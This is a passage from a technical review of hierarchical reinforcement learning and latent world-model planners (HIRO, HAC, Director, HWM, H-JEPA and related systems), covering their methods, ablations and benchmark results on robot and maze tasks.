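Both levels learn from a store of past experience, which takes far fewer trials than learning only from the newest attempts. For the manager, each entry records a starting state, the subgoal, the worker's ten actions, the task reward and the final state. To correct an outdated entry, HIRO keeps the actions and the outcome but replaces the subgoal with one that would make today's worker act in the same way. If the worker's policy is μ and the stored actions are a₁ to a₁₀, it looks for the subgoal g that minimises

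Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g_i)‖²,

where g_i is what remains of g at step i. HIRO does not search all possible subgoals. It compares ten candidates: the original, the change in position that the robot actually achieved, and eight random variations on that change.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which must learn to walk as well as find its way. In Ant Maze, it has to get round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands in front of the target. Heading straight for the target jams the block in the passage, so the ant must first walk round the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. After up to ten million steps of training, the best policies succeeded on average in 99% of attempts at Ant Maze, 92% at Ant Push and 66% at Ant Fall, while a flat policy made almost no progress.

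When it didn't rewrite old subgoals, HIRO still did fairly well in the simpler tasks but clearly worse in Ant Push and Ant Fall. Another way to avoid the problem is to train the worker first and then freeze it, so that subgoals keep their meaning. This worked better than HIRO in a task where the ant gathers apples in an open area. It did worse in the three navigation tasks, probably because the worker needed to learn new movements as the ant reached new places.

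### HAC: pretending that the worker succeeded

HAC stacks policies of the same kind. The top level receives the task's goal and outputs a subgoal for the level below. That level outputs a nearer subgoal for the next, and so on until the bottom level outputs a primitive action. Each level has at most H actions to reach its goal before control returns to the level above. In the robot experiments, H was 10 with three levels and usually between 20 and 30 with two levels.

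HAC addresses this by training each manager as if its worker were already perfect. If the manager set state A as the subgoal but the robot ended up in state B, HAC stores B as the subgoal instead. This substitute is called a *hindsight action*, and it stays valid however much the worker changes, because a perfect worker given B would have reached it.

HAC and HIRO train the manager differently when a worker makes consistent mistakes. Suppose the cup robot always covers only half the distance its manager asks for, and has just moved one metre. HIRO would tend to record an order for two metres, because that order makes the current worker move one metre. HAC would record an order for one metre. HIRO's manager therefore learns to handle the worker as it is now, while HAC's manager learns what will work once the worker has improved. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may not be able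 to learn much until its worker's behaviour stabilises.

A robot rarely gets a useful learning signal when it keeps missing its goal, so HAC also copies each stretch of experience and replaces the goal in the copy with a state the robot did reach. Every attempt then includes a success from which each level can learn.

Because HAC trains the manager as if the worker were perfect, the manager learns only about subgoals that the robot reached, so its estimates for distant ones are guesses and can be far too high. HAC therefore tests 30% of its subgoals. During a test, the lower levels act without their usual random exploration, and the manager gets a penalty of −H if they miss the subgoal. Without tests, managers learned to set subgoals that no worker could reach in time. Performance also fell when Levy and colleagues penalised every miss, including those caused by random exploration, probably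 because managers then set subgoals too close together.

In HAC's experiments, three levels did better than two and two did better than one in every task, from grid mazes to a simulated ant robot moving through four rooms. According to a later paper by HIRO's developers, HAC found good policies with three to five times fewer interactions than flat methods.

With two levels, HAC also beat HIRO on all three robot tasks in Levy and colleagues' comparison. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's style of relabelling did better than HAC's on a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning compared with no relabelling. HIRO's developers also tried relabelling the worker's goals at random, which helped at first and then held performance back.

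### Director: fresh experience from a world model

HIRO's subgoals are positions, which a robot with only a camera cannot measure directly. Director instead learns a world model from images and sets its subgoals in the model's latent space. A latent state has 1,024 numbers, too many for a manager to choose well. So another network, the *goal autoencoder*, learns to compress latent states into short codes and to expand the codes back into latent states. A code has eight positions with eight possible values each, which allows about 17 million subgoals. The manager picks a code, the autoencoder expands it into a latent state g, and the worker tries to bring its latent state s close to g. When Hafner and colleagues let the manager choose all 1,024 numbers directly, it still learned some tasks but failed on the tasks with the rarest rewards.

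The worker's reward is

(g · s) / m², where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s.

If s and g have the same length, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If s points the same way as g but is only half as long, the reward is 0.5. The ordinary cosine would still be 1, so the worker could stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement is enough to point in any direction.

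Director avoids the problem of outdated subgoals by training its manager and worker on newly generated experience. Its world model starts from recorded states and generates 16-step rollouts in which the current manager sets subgoals for the current worker. The subgoals don't need correcting because each rollout reflects how the current worker responds to them.

Director's main test was also an ant in a maze, but it was much harder than HIRO's. The ant's only inputs were its own camera and joint sensors, and it got a reward only while touching the target. An episode lasted 3,000 primitive actions, or one minute. Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four mazes. Dreamer, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest. In a second test, the agent had to step on up to six coloured pads in the right order to get any reward. Director solved every version,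 while a flat agent with a strong exploration bonus struggled with five pads and failed completely with six.

Director's manager sets subgoals that each span several primitive steps, but *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that its world model still predicts one primitive step at a time. Predicting where a subgoal leads therefore requires simulating every action the worker takes. Hafner and colleagues suggest learning a model of the longer steps, partly because the length of the training sequences would otherwise have to grow exponentially with the number of levels.

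### Short-sighted workers and a distant goal

Reward hiding makes the worker in all three systems short-sighted by design. If the cup robot's manager asks the worker to stand in the kitchen doorway, the worker gets no extra reward for arriving in a good position to pick up the cup, or for anything that happens after it reaches the doorway. Only the manager's reward depends on the errand. Together, the two can still spend a whole episode working towards a goal that is not in the worker's objective.

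In HIRO, both levels use a discount factor γ of 0.99, but the worker applies it once per primitive action and the manager once per subgoal, which is every ten primitive actions. The evaluation horizon, usually measured as 1/(1 − γ) steps, is therefore 100 primitive actions for the worker (ten seconds of simulated time in the ant tasks) and 1,000 for the manager, twice the length of an episode. A reward 500 actions away keeps less than 1% of its weight at the worker's rate and about 60% at the manager's. The option models of Sutton and colleagues discount every base time step, so longer steps don't extend the evaluation horizon as they do in HIRO. A rule that fixed γ at 0.99 on every level would not prevent HIRO's tenfold extension.

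HAC limits each level to H of its own steps towards any goal. With three levels and H = 10, the whole stack can take up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 primitive actions towards the top goal, and each added level would multiply that by ten.

In Director, a 16-step rollout contains only two of the manager's decisions. A learned value estimate accounts for rewards beyond the rollout, so Director, too, uses a short look-ahead to pursue a goal hundreds of steps away.

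The worker sometimes handles more than the next few steps. In HIRO and Director, the manager can change the subgoal only at fixed intervals, but reaching the subgoal can take much longer than one interval. Director's worker can learn to reach distant subgoals because its value estimate for the subgoal extends beyond the eight-step interval. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often chose the most distant subgoals the worker could reach. In one of the ant mazes, it set many intermediate subgoals early in training and fewer later, when the worker could go further alone. In the video game Pong, the manager's subgoal was a higher number on the score display, and the worker learned to beat the opponent. The division of work can therefore shift during training, and the worker may end up doing most of the task.

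### Does the benefit come from thinking in long steps?

A flat policy that sees the full state can in principle do anything a hierarchy can, so it is not obvious why HIRO succeeded where flat agents failed. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the possible reasons. Long steps might make it easier to learn from experience, because fewer decisions lie between an action and its reward. They might also produce better experience, because a robot that heads for one place for a while gets further than one that changes direction at every step. Subgoals such as positions might also help in both ways, because they are more meaningful than motor commands.

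The experiments used Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant must push a small block to a target. HIRO uses its ten-step interval both to collect experience and to train the manager, so the experiments varied the interval separately for each. For training, an interval longer than one step was crucial in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but making it longer still brought no clear gain. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks. Neither effect was large enough to explain the gap between HIRO and the flat agents.

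Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent chose primitive actions without subgoals, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If HIRO's advantage came from how it learned, the shadow agent should have done worse. It roughly matched HIRO in three tasks and did slightly worse in Ant Maze, provided that it learned from the rewards of three steps at a time instead of one. Learning from three-step rewards did not help a flat agent trained without HIRO's experience.

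That left exploration. Nachum and colleagues built two simple agents that explore somewhat like a hierarchy but have no manager:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat policy on the task and another to reach random positions. The agent switches between them at random every few steps, with a 20% chance of picking the explorer.
- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat policies on the task and picks one at random every few steps.

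Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in the harder block task, and Switching Ensemble fell short in Ant Push. The paper concludes that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration. Jong, Hester and Stone found something similar for options in 2008.

The experiments are well designed, but they do not rule out a benefit from a longer horizon. The paper's formulas for three-step rewards apply a single discount for all three steps. At HIRO's default discount of 0.99, this extends the flat agent's evaluation horizon from about 100 to 300 primitive actions. The experiments do not separate the effect of this longer horizon from that of faster learning. The tasks were also fairly short, at about 500 steps, and each agent learned only one. Nachum and colleagues note that hierarchy might help more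 when an agent can reuse skills across tasks.

Director's results fit the exploration account. Its ant learned the maze only when the manager received the bonus for unfamiliar states. Giving the worker the bonus as well hurt performance because the leg movements became too chaotic.

But hierarchies also do better when there is no exploration. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In a large ant maze, a two-level agent called HIQL succeeded in 90% of attempts and a flat one in 16%, although both learned from the same data with the same kind of value estimate.

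One reason is that a distant goal gives very little guidance on what to do next. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. If the goal is 500 steps away, getting one step closer raises the value by about 0.00007, which a neural network's errors can easily hide. If a subgoal is ten steps away, the same step raises its value by 0.009, well over 100 times as much. When Zhou and Kao scored the flat agent's actions by progress towards subgoals, its success rose to 55%. They attribute the remaining gap to the data. A recording is much more likely to contain good actions for reaching a place a few steps away than one at the other end of the maze, and HIQL's worker trains only on nearby places.

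They then transferred both advantages to a flat policy. Their method first trains a worker on nearby subgoals. It then trains a single policy for distant goals to copy what the worker would do when given subgoals from the recordings, with more weight on subgoals that bring the goal closer. Across 20 sets of recordings, covering walking and object handling, this policy matched or beat the best existing methods, including hierarchical ones. It was also the only one to make substantial progress in the largest maze for a humanoid robot. The trained policy pursues goals as distant as the hierarchy does, but it chooses each primitive action directly from the current state and the final goal, without a manager or subgoals.

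In 2019 and again in 2025, researchers trained flat policies differently and reproduced most of what a hierarchy of policies achieved. The case for long steps is stronger when the agent also plans with them. The jumpy planner of Farebrother and colleagues did much better than single-step planning, and exploration cannot explain the difference because neither planner gathered new experience. The jumpy planner also outperformed leading hierarchical agents that learn a manager instead of planning.

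*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), takes a broader view than the 2019 paper and lists exploration as one of several benefits of hierarchy. The others are working out which decisions led to a result, reusing skills in new tasks, planning, and making behaviour easier for people to follow. As with options, all of these depend on a division into subtasks that suits the problem and is worth the effort of finding it. The survey still lists non-stationarity as an open problem, more than three decades after the feudal maze.

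*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) describes a planner that sets subgoals for problems such as planning a route over several days with a limited travel budget, where chance events can upset the plan. Some subgoals take much more effort than others, so a fixed interval between subgoals, as in HIRO and Director, fits badly. The higher level instead chooses a subgoal from a learned set and then a step budget, which limits how many primitive steps the lower level may take on that subgoal.

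The higher level chooses the subgoal by searching through possible sequences of subgoals with a world model that predicts the outcome of each subgoal in a single step, however long it takes to carry out. The system outperformed strong flat and hierarchical methods on its test problems. Like HIRO's manager, it discounts once per decision, although its decisions, unlike HIRO's, vary in length. Wang and colleagues describe this as an approximation that simplifies the search and makes training more stable. Discounting this way also makes the planner's evaluation horizon, measured in primitive steps, depend on how long its subgoals take.

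## How do joint-embedding world models plan at two timescales?

The managers in HIRO, HAC and Director output a subgoal directly, without comparing alternatives. A higher level can instead search for a subgoal by predicting where different sequences of long steps would lead, picking the sequence that ends closest to the goal, and passing the first predicted state in that sequence to the level below. For a robot that works from camera images, this requires a world model that can predict several seconds ahead. Many recent planners of this kind use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a compact description of the future image instead of the image itself.

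### Predicting a description instead of pixels

Nobody can predict every pixel of a video. In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) gives the examples of the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes on LeCun's proposal, that a model that has to output a single image learns to output the average of all the likely ones, which is blurry.

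A JEPA, which has an encoder and a predictor like the world models described earlier, avoids the problem by comparing descriptions. Let s_x be the encoded form of the current observation x, and s_y that of a later observation y. Training reduces the error

D(s_y, Pred(s_x)),

where Pred is the predictor and D is a distance between vectors. Because the encoder learns as well, it can leave out details that the predictor could not have foreseen. For the cup robot, a good description would keep the position of the cup and drop the flicker of a television.

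Some important things are unpredictable, such as which branch a car will take at a fork in the road. The car's later position depends on the branch, so LeCun gives the predictor an extra input, which could be 0 for left and 1 for right. In a robot planner, the robot's own actions provide much of this information, since they largely determine what happens.

Training on this error alone can lead to a failure called *collapse*. Suppose the encoder turned every image into the vector (0, 0, 0). The predictor could then achieve zero error by always outputting (0, 0, 0), but the vectors would contain no information about the room.

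One remedy, VICReg, adds two penalties to the training objective. The first applies to any component of the vector that varies too little across a batch of examples. In a common form it equals max(0, 1 − σ), where σ is the component's standard deviation, so the penalty is 1 for a constant component and zero when σ is 1 or more. This penalty alone would still allow every component to carry the same information, so the second pushes the covariance between different components towards zero.

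Designers can also freeze an encoder already trained on other images. Because training no longer changes the encoder, it cannot collapse, but it also cannot learn to drop details that are hard to predict.

### LeCun's proposal for stacked models

In the 2022 paper, LeCun proposed stacking such models. The first JEPA makes detailed short-term predictions. The second takes the first one's vectors as input, compresses them further and makes longer-term predictions. For example, a driver can predict the car's exact path over the next few seconds from the movements of the wheel and pedals. Over a longer drive, the path also depends on traffic lights and other cars, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive, because that prediction leaves out the detail.

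A planner could then work from the top down. The top level searches for the sequence of high-level actions that minimizes a cost function, which measures how far a predicted high-level state is from what the task requires. Each high-level action is a condition for the level below to satisfy, such as being at the train station on the way to work, rather than a movement. The lower level searches for its own actions to meet those conditions, and with more levels the process repeats down to the control of single muscles. LeCun noted that most earlier methods needed people to define the intermediate steps in advance, whereas this system would learn them.

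LeCun also called the top-down procedure greedy and suggested that optimising all levels together would be better. A strictly top-down search fixes the conditions set at the top level before searching for a way to meet them at the lower level, so they may be impossible to meet.

This design had not been tested in a trained system. A year later, Dawid and LeCun still presented the stacked architecture only as a possible starting point.

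### HWM: two predictors in one latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, first released in April 2026 by researchers at Meta and several universities, describes HWM, a working planner similar to LeCun's design. Unlike in his design, both levels share a single latent space, so the lower level can directly target a state that the higher level predicts. *H-JEPA* later trained each level with its own latent space.

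The lower level uses an ordinary world model, F₁, which predicts the result of one primitive action at a time. The higher level uses a second predictor, F₂, which learns from recordings to predict the result of a whole chunk of primitive actions in one step. F₂ takes as input a *macro-action*, a short code for the chunk.

1. Take a stretch of recorded movement and pick a few moments in it as waypoints.
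2. Encode the image at each waypoint as a latent state.
3. Feed all the primitive actions between two waypoints into an *action encoder*, a network that compresses them into one macro-action.
4. Let F₂ predict the next waypoint's latent state from the waypoints and macro-actions so far, and adjust both F₂ and the action encoder to reduce the error.

In experiments with a Franka robot arm, the stretches lasted up to four seconds and had three waypoints: the start, the end and a random moment in between. Two seconds of movement can contain 16 primitive actions of seven numbers each, or 112 numbers, while a macro-action has four, so the higher level has a far smaller search. The training data were about 130 hours of robot recordings, without rewards or task labels.

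Because the chunks vary in length, a macro-action has no fixed duration. A plan of two macro-actions may cover less than a second of movement or about four seconds, so the higher level's search depth alone does not determine how far ahead it plans.

Both levels plan by minimising an *energy*, which is a score where lower is better. As in the flat planner, z₁ is the current latent state and z_g the encoded goal picture. The higher level searches for the H macro-actions l₁…l_H that minimise

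E₂ = ‖z_g − F₂(l₁…l_H; z₁)‖,

where F₂(…) is the last latent state of the rollout and ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. Let z̃₁ be the state that F₂ predicts after the first macro-action of the best sequence. This state becomes the subgoal, and the lower level searches for the h primitive actions a₁…a_h that minimise

E₁ = ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁…a_h; z₁)‖.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the arm hovers over the middle of a table. The cup is on the right, and the goal picture shows the cup on the left with the gripper beside it. The arm has to move right first, away from where it should end up.

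In a made-up example, the latent distance to the goal starts at 10. If the empty gripper moves left, the distance drops to 7, because the arm now matches the picture even though the cup doesn't. If the gripper moves right and closes around the cup, the distance rises to 12. A flat planner that looks only a few primitive actions ahead will go left and get stuck at 7.

HWM handles the same situation in these steps.

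1. It encodes the camera image and the goal picture.
2. The higher level draws 3,000 pairs of macro-actions, predicts where each pair ends, keeps the best 22 and draws new pairs near them. It does this for 15 rounds. "Go left, stay there" ends at a distance of 7, and "grip the cup, carry it left" ends at a distance of 1, so the second pair wins.
3. The predicted state after the first macro-action, with the gripper closed around the cup, becomes the subgoal.
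4. The lower level draws 800 pairs of primitive actions and narrows them down in five rounds. It measures distance to the subgoal, so moving right now improves the score.
5. The arm executes one primitive action, takes a new image, and both levels plan again.

E₂ does not penalize the detour through a distance of 12 in step 2, because it scores only the end of the plan. This caused problems in a later system, because the lower level receives the state after the first macro-action, which E₂ does not score.

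HWM's settings differ between tasks. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the higher level starts by planning five macro-actions when the goal is 75 time steps away. It plans one fewer after every 25 time steps, down to a minimum of one. The designers chose the starting number for each distance, so the planner did not have to determine how far ahead to plan.

### How well HWM works

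The table compares HWM with flat planners that use the same kind of low-level world model.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 0 of 50 trials | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Franka arm: the same with a box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Franka arm: open or close a drawer | 10 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Push-T, goal 25 time steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 time steps | 55% | 78% |
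| Push-T, 75 time steps | 17% | 61% |
| Unseen mazes, path of 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen mazes, 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Unseen mazes, 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The 50 trials with each object were five repetitions of ten start and goal positions, and the repetitions nearly always had the same outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the cup, 55% to 82%, is therefore too narrow, because it was calculated as if the trials were independent. Still, HWM succeeded at least once in eight of the ten positions, failing every time in the other two with both objects, while the flat planner succeeded in none.

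In a further test, the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the arm gripping the object as an intermediate goal, and it succeeded in 80% of trials with both the cup and the box. HWM also reached 80% with these pictures. The low-level world model was therefore good enough for the task, and the flat planner had lacked only a subgoal. This agrees with what Alrasheed and colleagues found in simulation with subgoals from an expert.

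The researchers also tested vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. The best of them, π0.5-DROID, moved the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. These results are only loosely comparable with HWM's, because HWM trained on much less data and was given a goal picture, while π0.5-DROID was given instructions in words. Its success also depended on how those instructions were worded. When asked to put the cup on the shelf, it aimed for a shelf in the background.

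HWM was trained on 25 maze layouts and tested on 20 new ones. Its 39-point gain on the longest paths may be overstated. In a separate comparison of model sizes, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists 63% for a flat planner on the same paths, which would make the gain 20 points.

Extra network capacity does not explain the gains. On Push-T, HWM has 94 million parameters, compared with 44 million for the flat planner in the table. A flat planner with 98 million did worse than the smaller one, succeeding 35% of the time at 50 time steps and 15% at 75. HWM could also match or beat the flat planner's success rate with as little as a third of the planning time.

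Long steps help partly by reducing compounding errors. To predict two seconds ahead, F₁ needs up to 16 predictions in a row, while F₂ needs one. On robot recordings, F₁ predicted better up to about one second ahead, and F₂ did from about one and a half seconds.

Compressing the actions matters at least as much. When the researchers had the higher level search over whole chunks of uncompressed primitive actions in the mazes, success fell from 95% to 52% on the medium paths and from 83% to 37% on the longest. The flat planner in the table did better on both, so adding a second level can lower success if its search space is too large.

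The size of the code also matters. On the Franka tasks, macro-actions of fewer than four numbers could not express a valid plan. With many more than four, the higher level proposed subgoals that the lower level could not reach by moving straight towards them. Performance was less sensitive to the length of the high-level steps. In the mazes, success on the longest paths rose from 50% with waypoints six time steps apart to 78% at twelve, then fell to 75% at fourteen.

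HWM's remaining failures on the real arm were mostly depth errors and near misses, which suggests that the subgoals lacked some of the detail needed for precise movements. The lower level cannot send feedback about such problems to the higher level during planning. HWM's developers propose adding this feedback, much as LeCun had suggested optimising the levels together.

### When the search fools its own model

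In *Mind the Gap* (July 2026), Caselli, Massafra and colleagues tested whether a second level would help an existing planner not designed for one. They took LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA that plans with a single level, and added an HWM-style top level with its own predictor and action encoder, leaving LeWM itself unchanged. They called the combination Hi-LeWM. The table gives its success rate on Push-T, averaged over three runs of 50 episodes.

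| Planner | Goal 25 time steps away | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search, subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With free search, as in HWM's basic scheme, adding the higher level made the planner worse at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the higher level's subgoals with true future states from the recording that each episode was based on. Success at 50 time steps rose to 73.3%. The lower level could follow good subgoals, so the main problem was the higher level's subgoals.

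They then compared the higher level's predictions with the recordings for plans of two macro-actions. With the recorded macro-actions, the mean squared error was 0.081 at the first waypoint and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions chosen by search, it was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, but the first waypoint, which the lower level had to aim for, was far from any useful position.

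This can happen because macro-actions are vectors of numbers. During training, F₂ receives only the codes that the action encoder produces from real movements. A free search can try any vector, including many that correspond to no real movement, and F₂ will still output a prediction. The search then favours vectors whose predictions happen to look good. Flat planners also exploit errors in their models, but they consider only sequences of commands that the robot can carry out.

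Caselli and colleagues therefore kept the search close to real movements. They encoded stretches of recorded actions as sequences of macro-actions, stored these in a bank, and limited the search to small variations on them. At 75 time steps, this raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%, which is 14.7 points above the flat planner. At 50 time steps, it was not enough by itself. The best results came from planning all the subgoals once at the start and then following them in order, which reached 64.0%, 11.3 points above the flat planner. Keeping the original subgoals worked less well at 75 time steps, probably because errors in a longer plan went uncorrected.

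These gains are somewhat inflated because the table shows each planner's best result from several settings. For the two longer distances, the researchers list eight settings for each version of Hi-LeWM's search, including the one with fixed subgoals, and three for the flat planner. The results also varied by task. In the task of moving a cube with a robot arm, free search beat the flat planner by 13 points at 75 time steps, and constraining the search added less than three more. The best setting there used a single macro-action, so the first waypoint was also the end of the plan.

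As a precaution against this problem, HWM already stored the 4,096 most recent macro-actions from training, started its search around their average and cut off extreme values of each number in a macro-action. This is a looser constraint than the bank, because four values that are each ordinary can still form an unrealistic combination. HWM's top-level model is also larger, with 75 million parameters on Push-T against 12.5 million for the part added in Hi-LeWM. Caselli and colleagues caution that their results do not show a general limit of hierarchical planning.

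In November, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, found the same mismatch in planners whose levels have separate latent spaces. On Push-T, the search found top-level plans with a predicted distance to the goal of 16.9, less than a tenth of the 215 predicted for the recorded actions of a human or scripted expert, but the planner succeeded in only 42% of 150 tasks. Plans from a learned network had a higher predicted distance, 73.7, and succeeded in 48%. The difference in success may be due to chance, but the search's much lower predicted distance clearly did not lead to more success.

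### Replacing the high-level search

If search exploits the model's errors, a designer can also train a network to propose subgoals that resemble what happened in recordings. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, June 2026) does this with LeWM as the lower level. Its *latent planner* takes the current latent state (and, in one version, a few earlier ones) and predicts what the latent state would be 25 time steps later in a successful demonstration. LeWM searches for primitive actions to reach that state, and after 25 time steps the latent planner predicts the next subgoal. This method needs no macro-actions, high-level search or goal picture.

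Masip and colleagues compared two versions against flat LeWM on 256 Push-T episodes per condition. The stronger version uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a prediction.

| Planner | Last 25 time steps of a demonstration | Last 75 | Random starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM, with goal picture | 94.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| FF-JEPA, single direct prediction | 77.0% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
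| FF-JEPA, diffusion | 96.1% | 91.8% | 82.4% |

The direct version adds 2 milliseconds to a planning cycle in which LeWM's search takes more than 900, and the diffusion version adds about 240. It still reached 76% from random starting positions after training on 200 carefully selected demonstrations instead of more than 8,000.

FF-JEPA's 91.8% is well above HWM's 61% at the same distance, but the tests differ. HWM had to reach whatever arrangement the goal picture showed, whereas FF-JEPA always had to move the block to the one target position in its training demonstrations. Its latent planner learned to reach only that goal, so a designer would need new demonstrations to give the system a different one, while HWM needs only a new picture.

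FF-JEPA can also reach goals much further away than it plans ahead. Its latent planner sets a subgoal only 25 time steps away, but by repeating this, FF-JEPA can complete tasks that take up to 300 time steps. The planner learns the final goal implicitly from the demonstrations, rather than receiving it as input or through an energy function.

Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, kept the goal picture. Their October system freezes a trained HWM model and adds a small network, the *condition head*. The head takes the current state, the goal and the number of long steps remaining, and produces a vector that replaces the macro-action. F₂ turns this vector into a subgoal, and the lower level searches for primitive actions as before.

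To train the head, Xiang and Liu cut recordings into segments and treat the last state of each segment as the goal. The head learns to make F₂ predict every intermediate state as well as the goal. Training on the intermediate states addresses the gap in E₂, which depends only on the end of the plan.

They tested the head with three trained HWM models on 50 fixed tasks in each of four simulated environments: moving a cube, Push-T, navigating four rooms, and steering a four-legged ant through a maze.

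| Planner | Cube | Push-T | Four rooms | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 26.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HWM with search | 51.3% | 48.7% | 72.0% | 35.3% |
| HWM with condition head | 70.4% | 48.7% | 100% | 71.1% |

HWM's search beat the flat planner clearly in three environments and only slightly on Push-T. This evidence from outside its developers' own tests supports using a second level. The head then added 19 to 36 points in the same three environments. It also made choosing subgoals more than 100 times faster, but whole test runs became only 1.3 to 4.4 times faster because the lower level still had to search.

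Placing subgoals evenly along a straight line in latent space from the current state to the goal worked in fewer than 5% of tasks. A point halfway between two latent states may not correspond to a situation the robot can reach, or to any real situation.

It is less clear how much F₂ still contributes. When Xiang and Liu trained a network to output the subgoal directly, without F₂, success was about the same in three environments and fell from 71% to 59% in the ant maze. They tested this with only one of the HWM models and call the drop suggestive. Such a network is much like the manager in HIRO or HIQL, except that the lower level here still plans with a world model.

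Li and colleagues replaced the search at nearly every stage but still used the world model to select a plan. Their top-level network proposes 32 plans, the frozen world model predicts where each one leads, and the planner picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In their Push-T test, success rose from 19% with one proposal to 48% with 32. Training rewards the network mainly for the best of its proposals, so a single one was bound to do badly. Selection by the world model still mattered, because averaging all 32 proposals gave only 28%. Refining the chosen plan with further search again reduced its predicted distance but did not reliably improve success.

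Across 30 trained models with two to four levels, the method performed significantly better than search in seven of ten settings, by up to 33 points, and was about 10 to 19 times faster on the long tasks. But it could not make up for a world model that was too coarse. On Push-T, the best version solved 65% of tasks with two levels, 18% with three and about 1% with four. Each top-level step in the four-level model covers 40 time steps. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of these steps, which makes the model miss how the pusher and the block make contact.

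## What do higher levels of a learned hierarchy keep and discard?

The four-level planner that failed on Push-T was too coarse for pushing a block, but coarseness can help in other tasks. A robot choosing a route through a house doesn't need the angle of every joint along the way, and predicting those angles would only add errors. In LeCun's 2022 proposal, each level therefore compresses its input further than the level below. HWM does not test that idea, because its two levels share one latent space and the upper level has to predict every detail that the lower level uses. *H-JEPA*, released in October 2026, gives each level its own latent space, and its experiments measure what information each level keeps.

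### A separate latent space for each level

Level 1 is LeWM, the small flat model from the Hi-LeWM experiments. It encodes camera images, and each of its prediction steps covers five time steps. Level 2 has its own encoder, a small network that maps a level-1 latent state to a level-2 one. Level 2 uses only every second level-1 state (a stride of 2), so each of its steps covers 10 time steps. Steps at levels 3 and 4 cover 20 and 40 time steps.

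Each upper level also has an action encoder, which compresses two actions from the level below into a macro-action of four numbers. The simulated ant in the maze tests has eight motors, so 40 time steps of movement contain 320 numbers, which the fourth level represents with four.

For each level, training minimises

prediction error + λ · SIGReg.

The prediction error is the squared distance between the next latent state that the level's predictor outputs and the one its encoder produces. SIGReg guards against collapse, as VICReg's penalties do. It projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and adds a penalty if the values along them do not follow a standard bell curve. Identical latent states would incur a large penalty. All levels train together, without rewards, and the errors of the upper levels also adjust the encoders below them.

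Planning runs from the top level down, as in HWM. The lower level cannot compare its own predictions with its subgoal directly, though, because the two are in different latent spaces. It first passes its prediction through the upper level's encoder. For two levels, the lower level minimises

‖E₂(ẑ₁) − ẑ₂‖²,

where ẑ₁ is the lower level's predicted state, E₂ the upper encoder and ẑ₂ the subgoal. If E₂ ignores the ant's legs, the lower level can reach a subgoal with its legs in any position. An HWM subgoal is a full low-level latent state, so a wrong leg position counts against the plan even when the ant is in the right place.

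### The ant's legs fade

To find out what a latent state contains, the researchers trained *probes*, small networks that predict a known fact about the scene, such as where the ant is, from the finished model's latent states. They divided each probe's squared error by the variance of the quantity it predicted, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

They probed the latent states for the ant's position in the maze, which takes two numbers to describe, and the state of its body, which takes 27, mostly joint angles and speeds. The body state became harder to recover at each higher level, while the position remained easy to recover. In images reconstructed from the latent states, the legs became less distinct at higher levels, but the ant's place in the maze did not.

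Higher levels probably lose information because of the training objective. An encoder reduces its level's prediction error by discarding whatever the predictor gets wrong, and the predictor gets more wrong as the time step grows. Averaging over time cannot explain the lost information, because each upper encoder receives a single lower-level state.

This is easier to see in a second environment, where an agent moves through four rooms that also contain a distractor dot. The dot drifts smoothly and jumps to a random place every 35 time steps on average. A level-1 step covers five time steps and rarely contains a jump, so the dot's next position is usually predictable. A level-4 step covers 40 time steps and usually contains at least one jump. As expected, the dot's position was harder to recover with probes at higher levels, but the agent's position was not.

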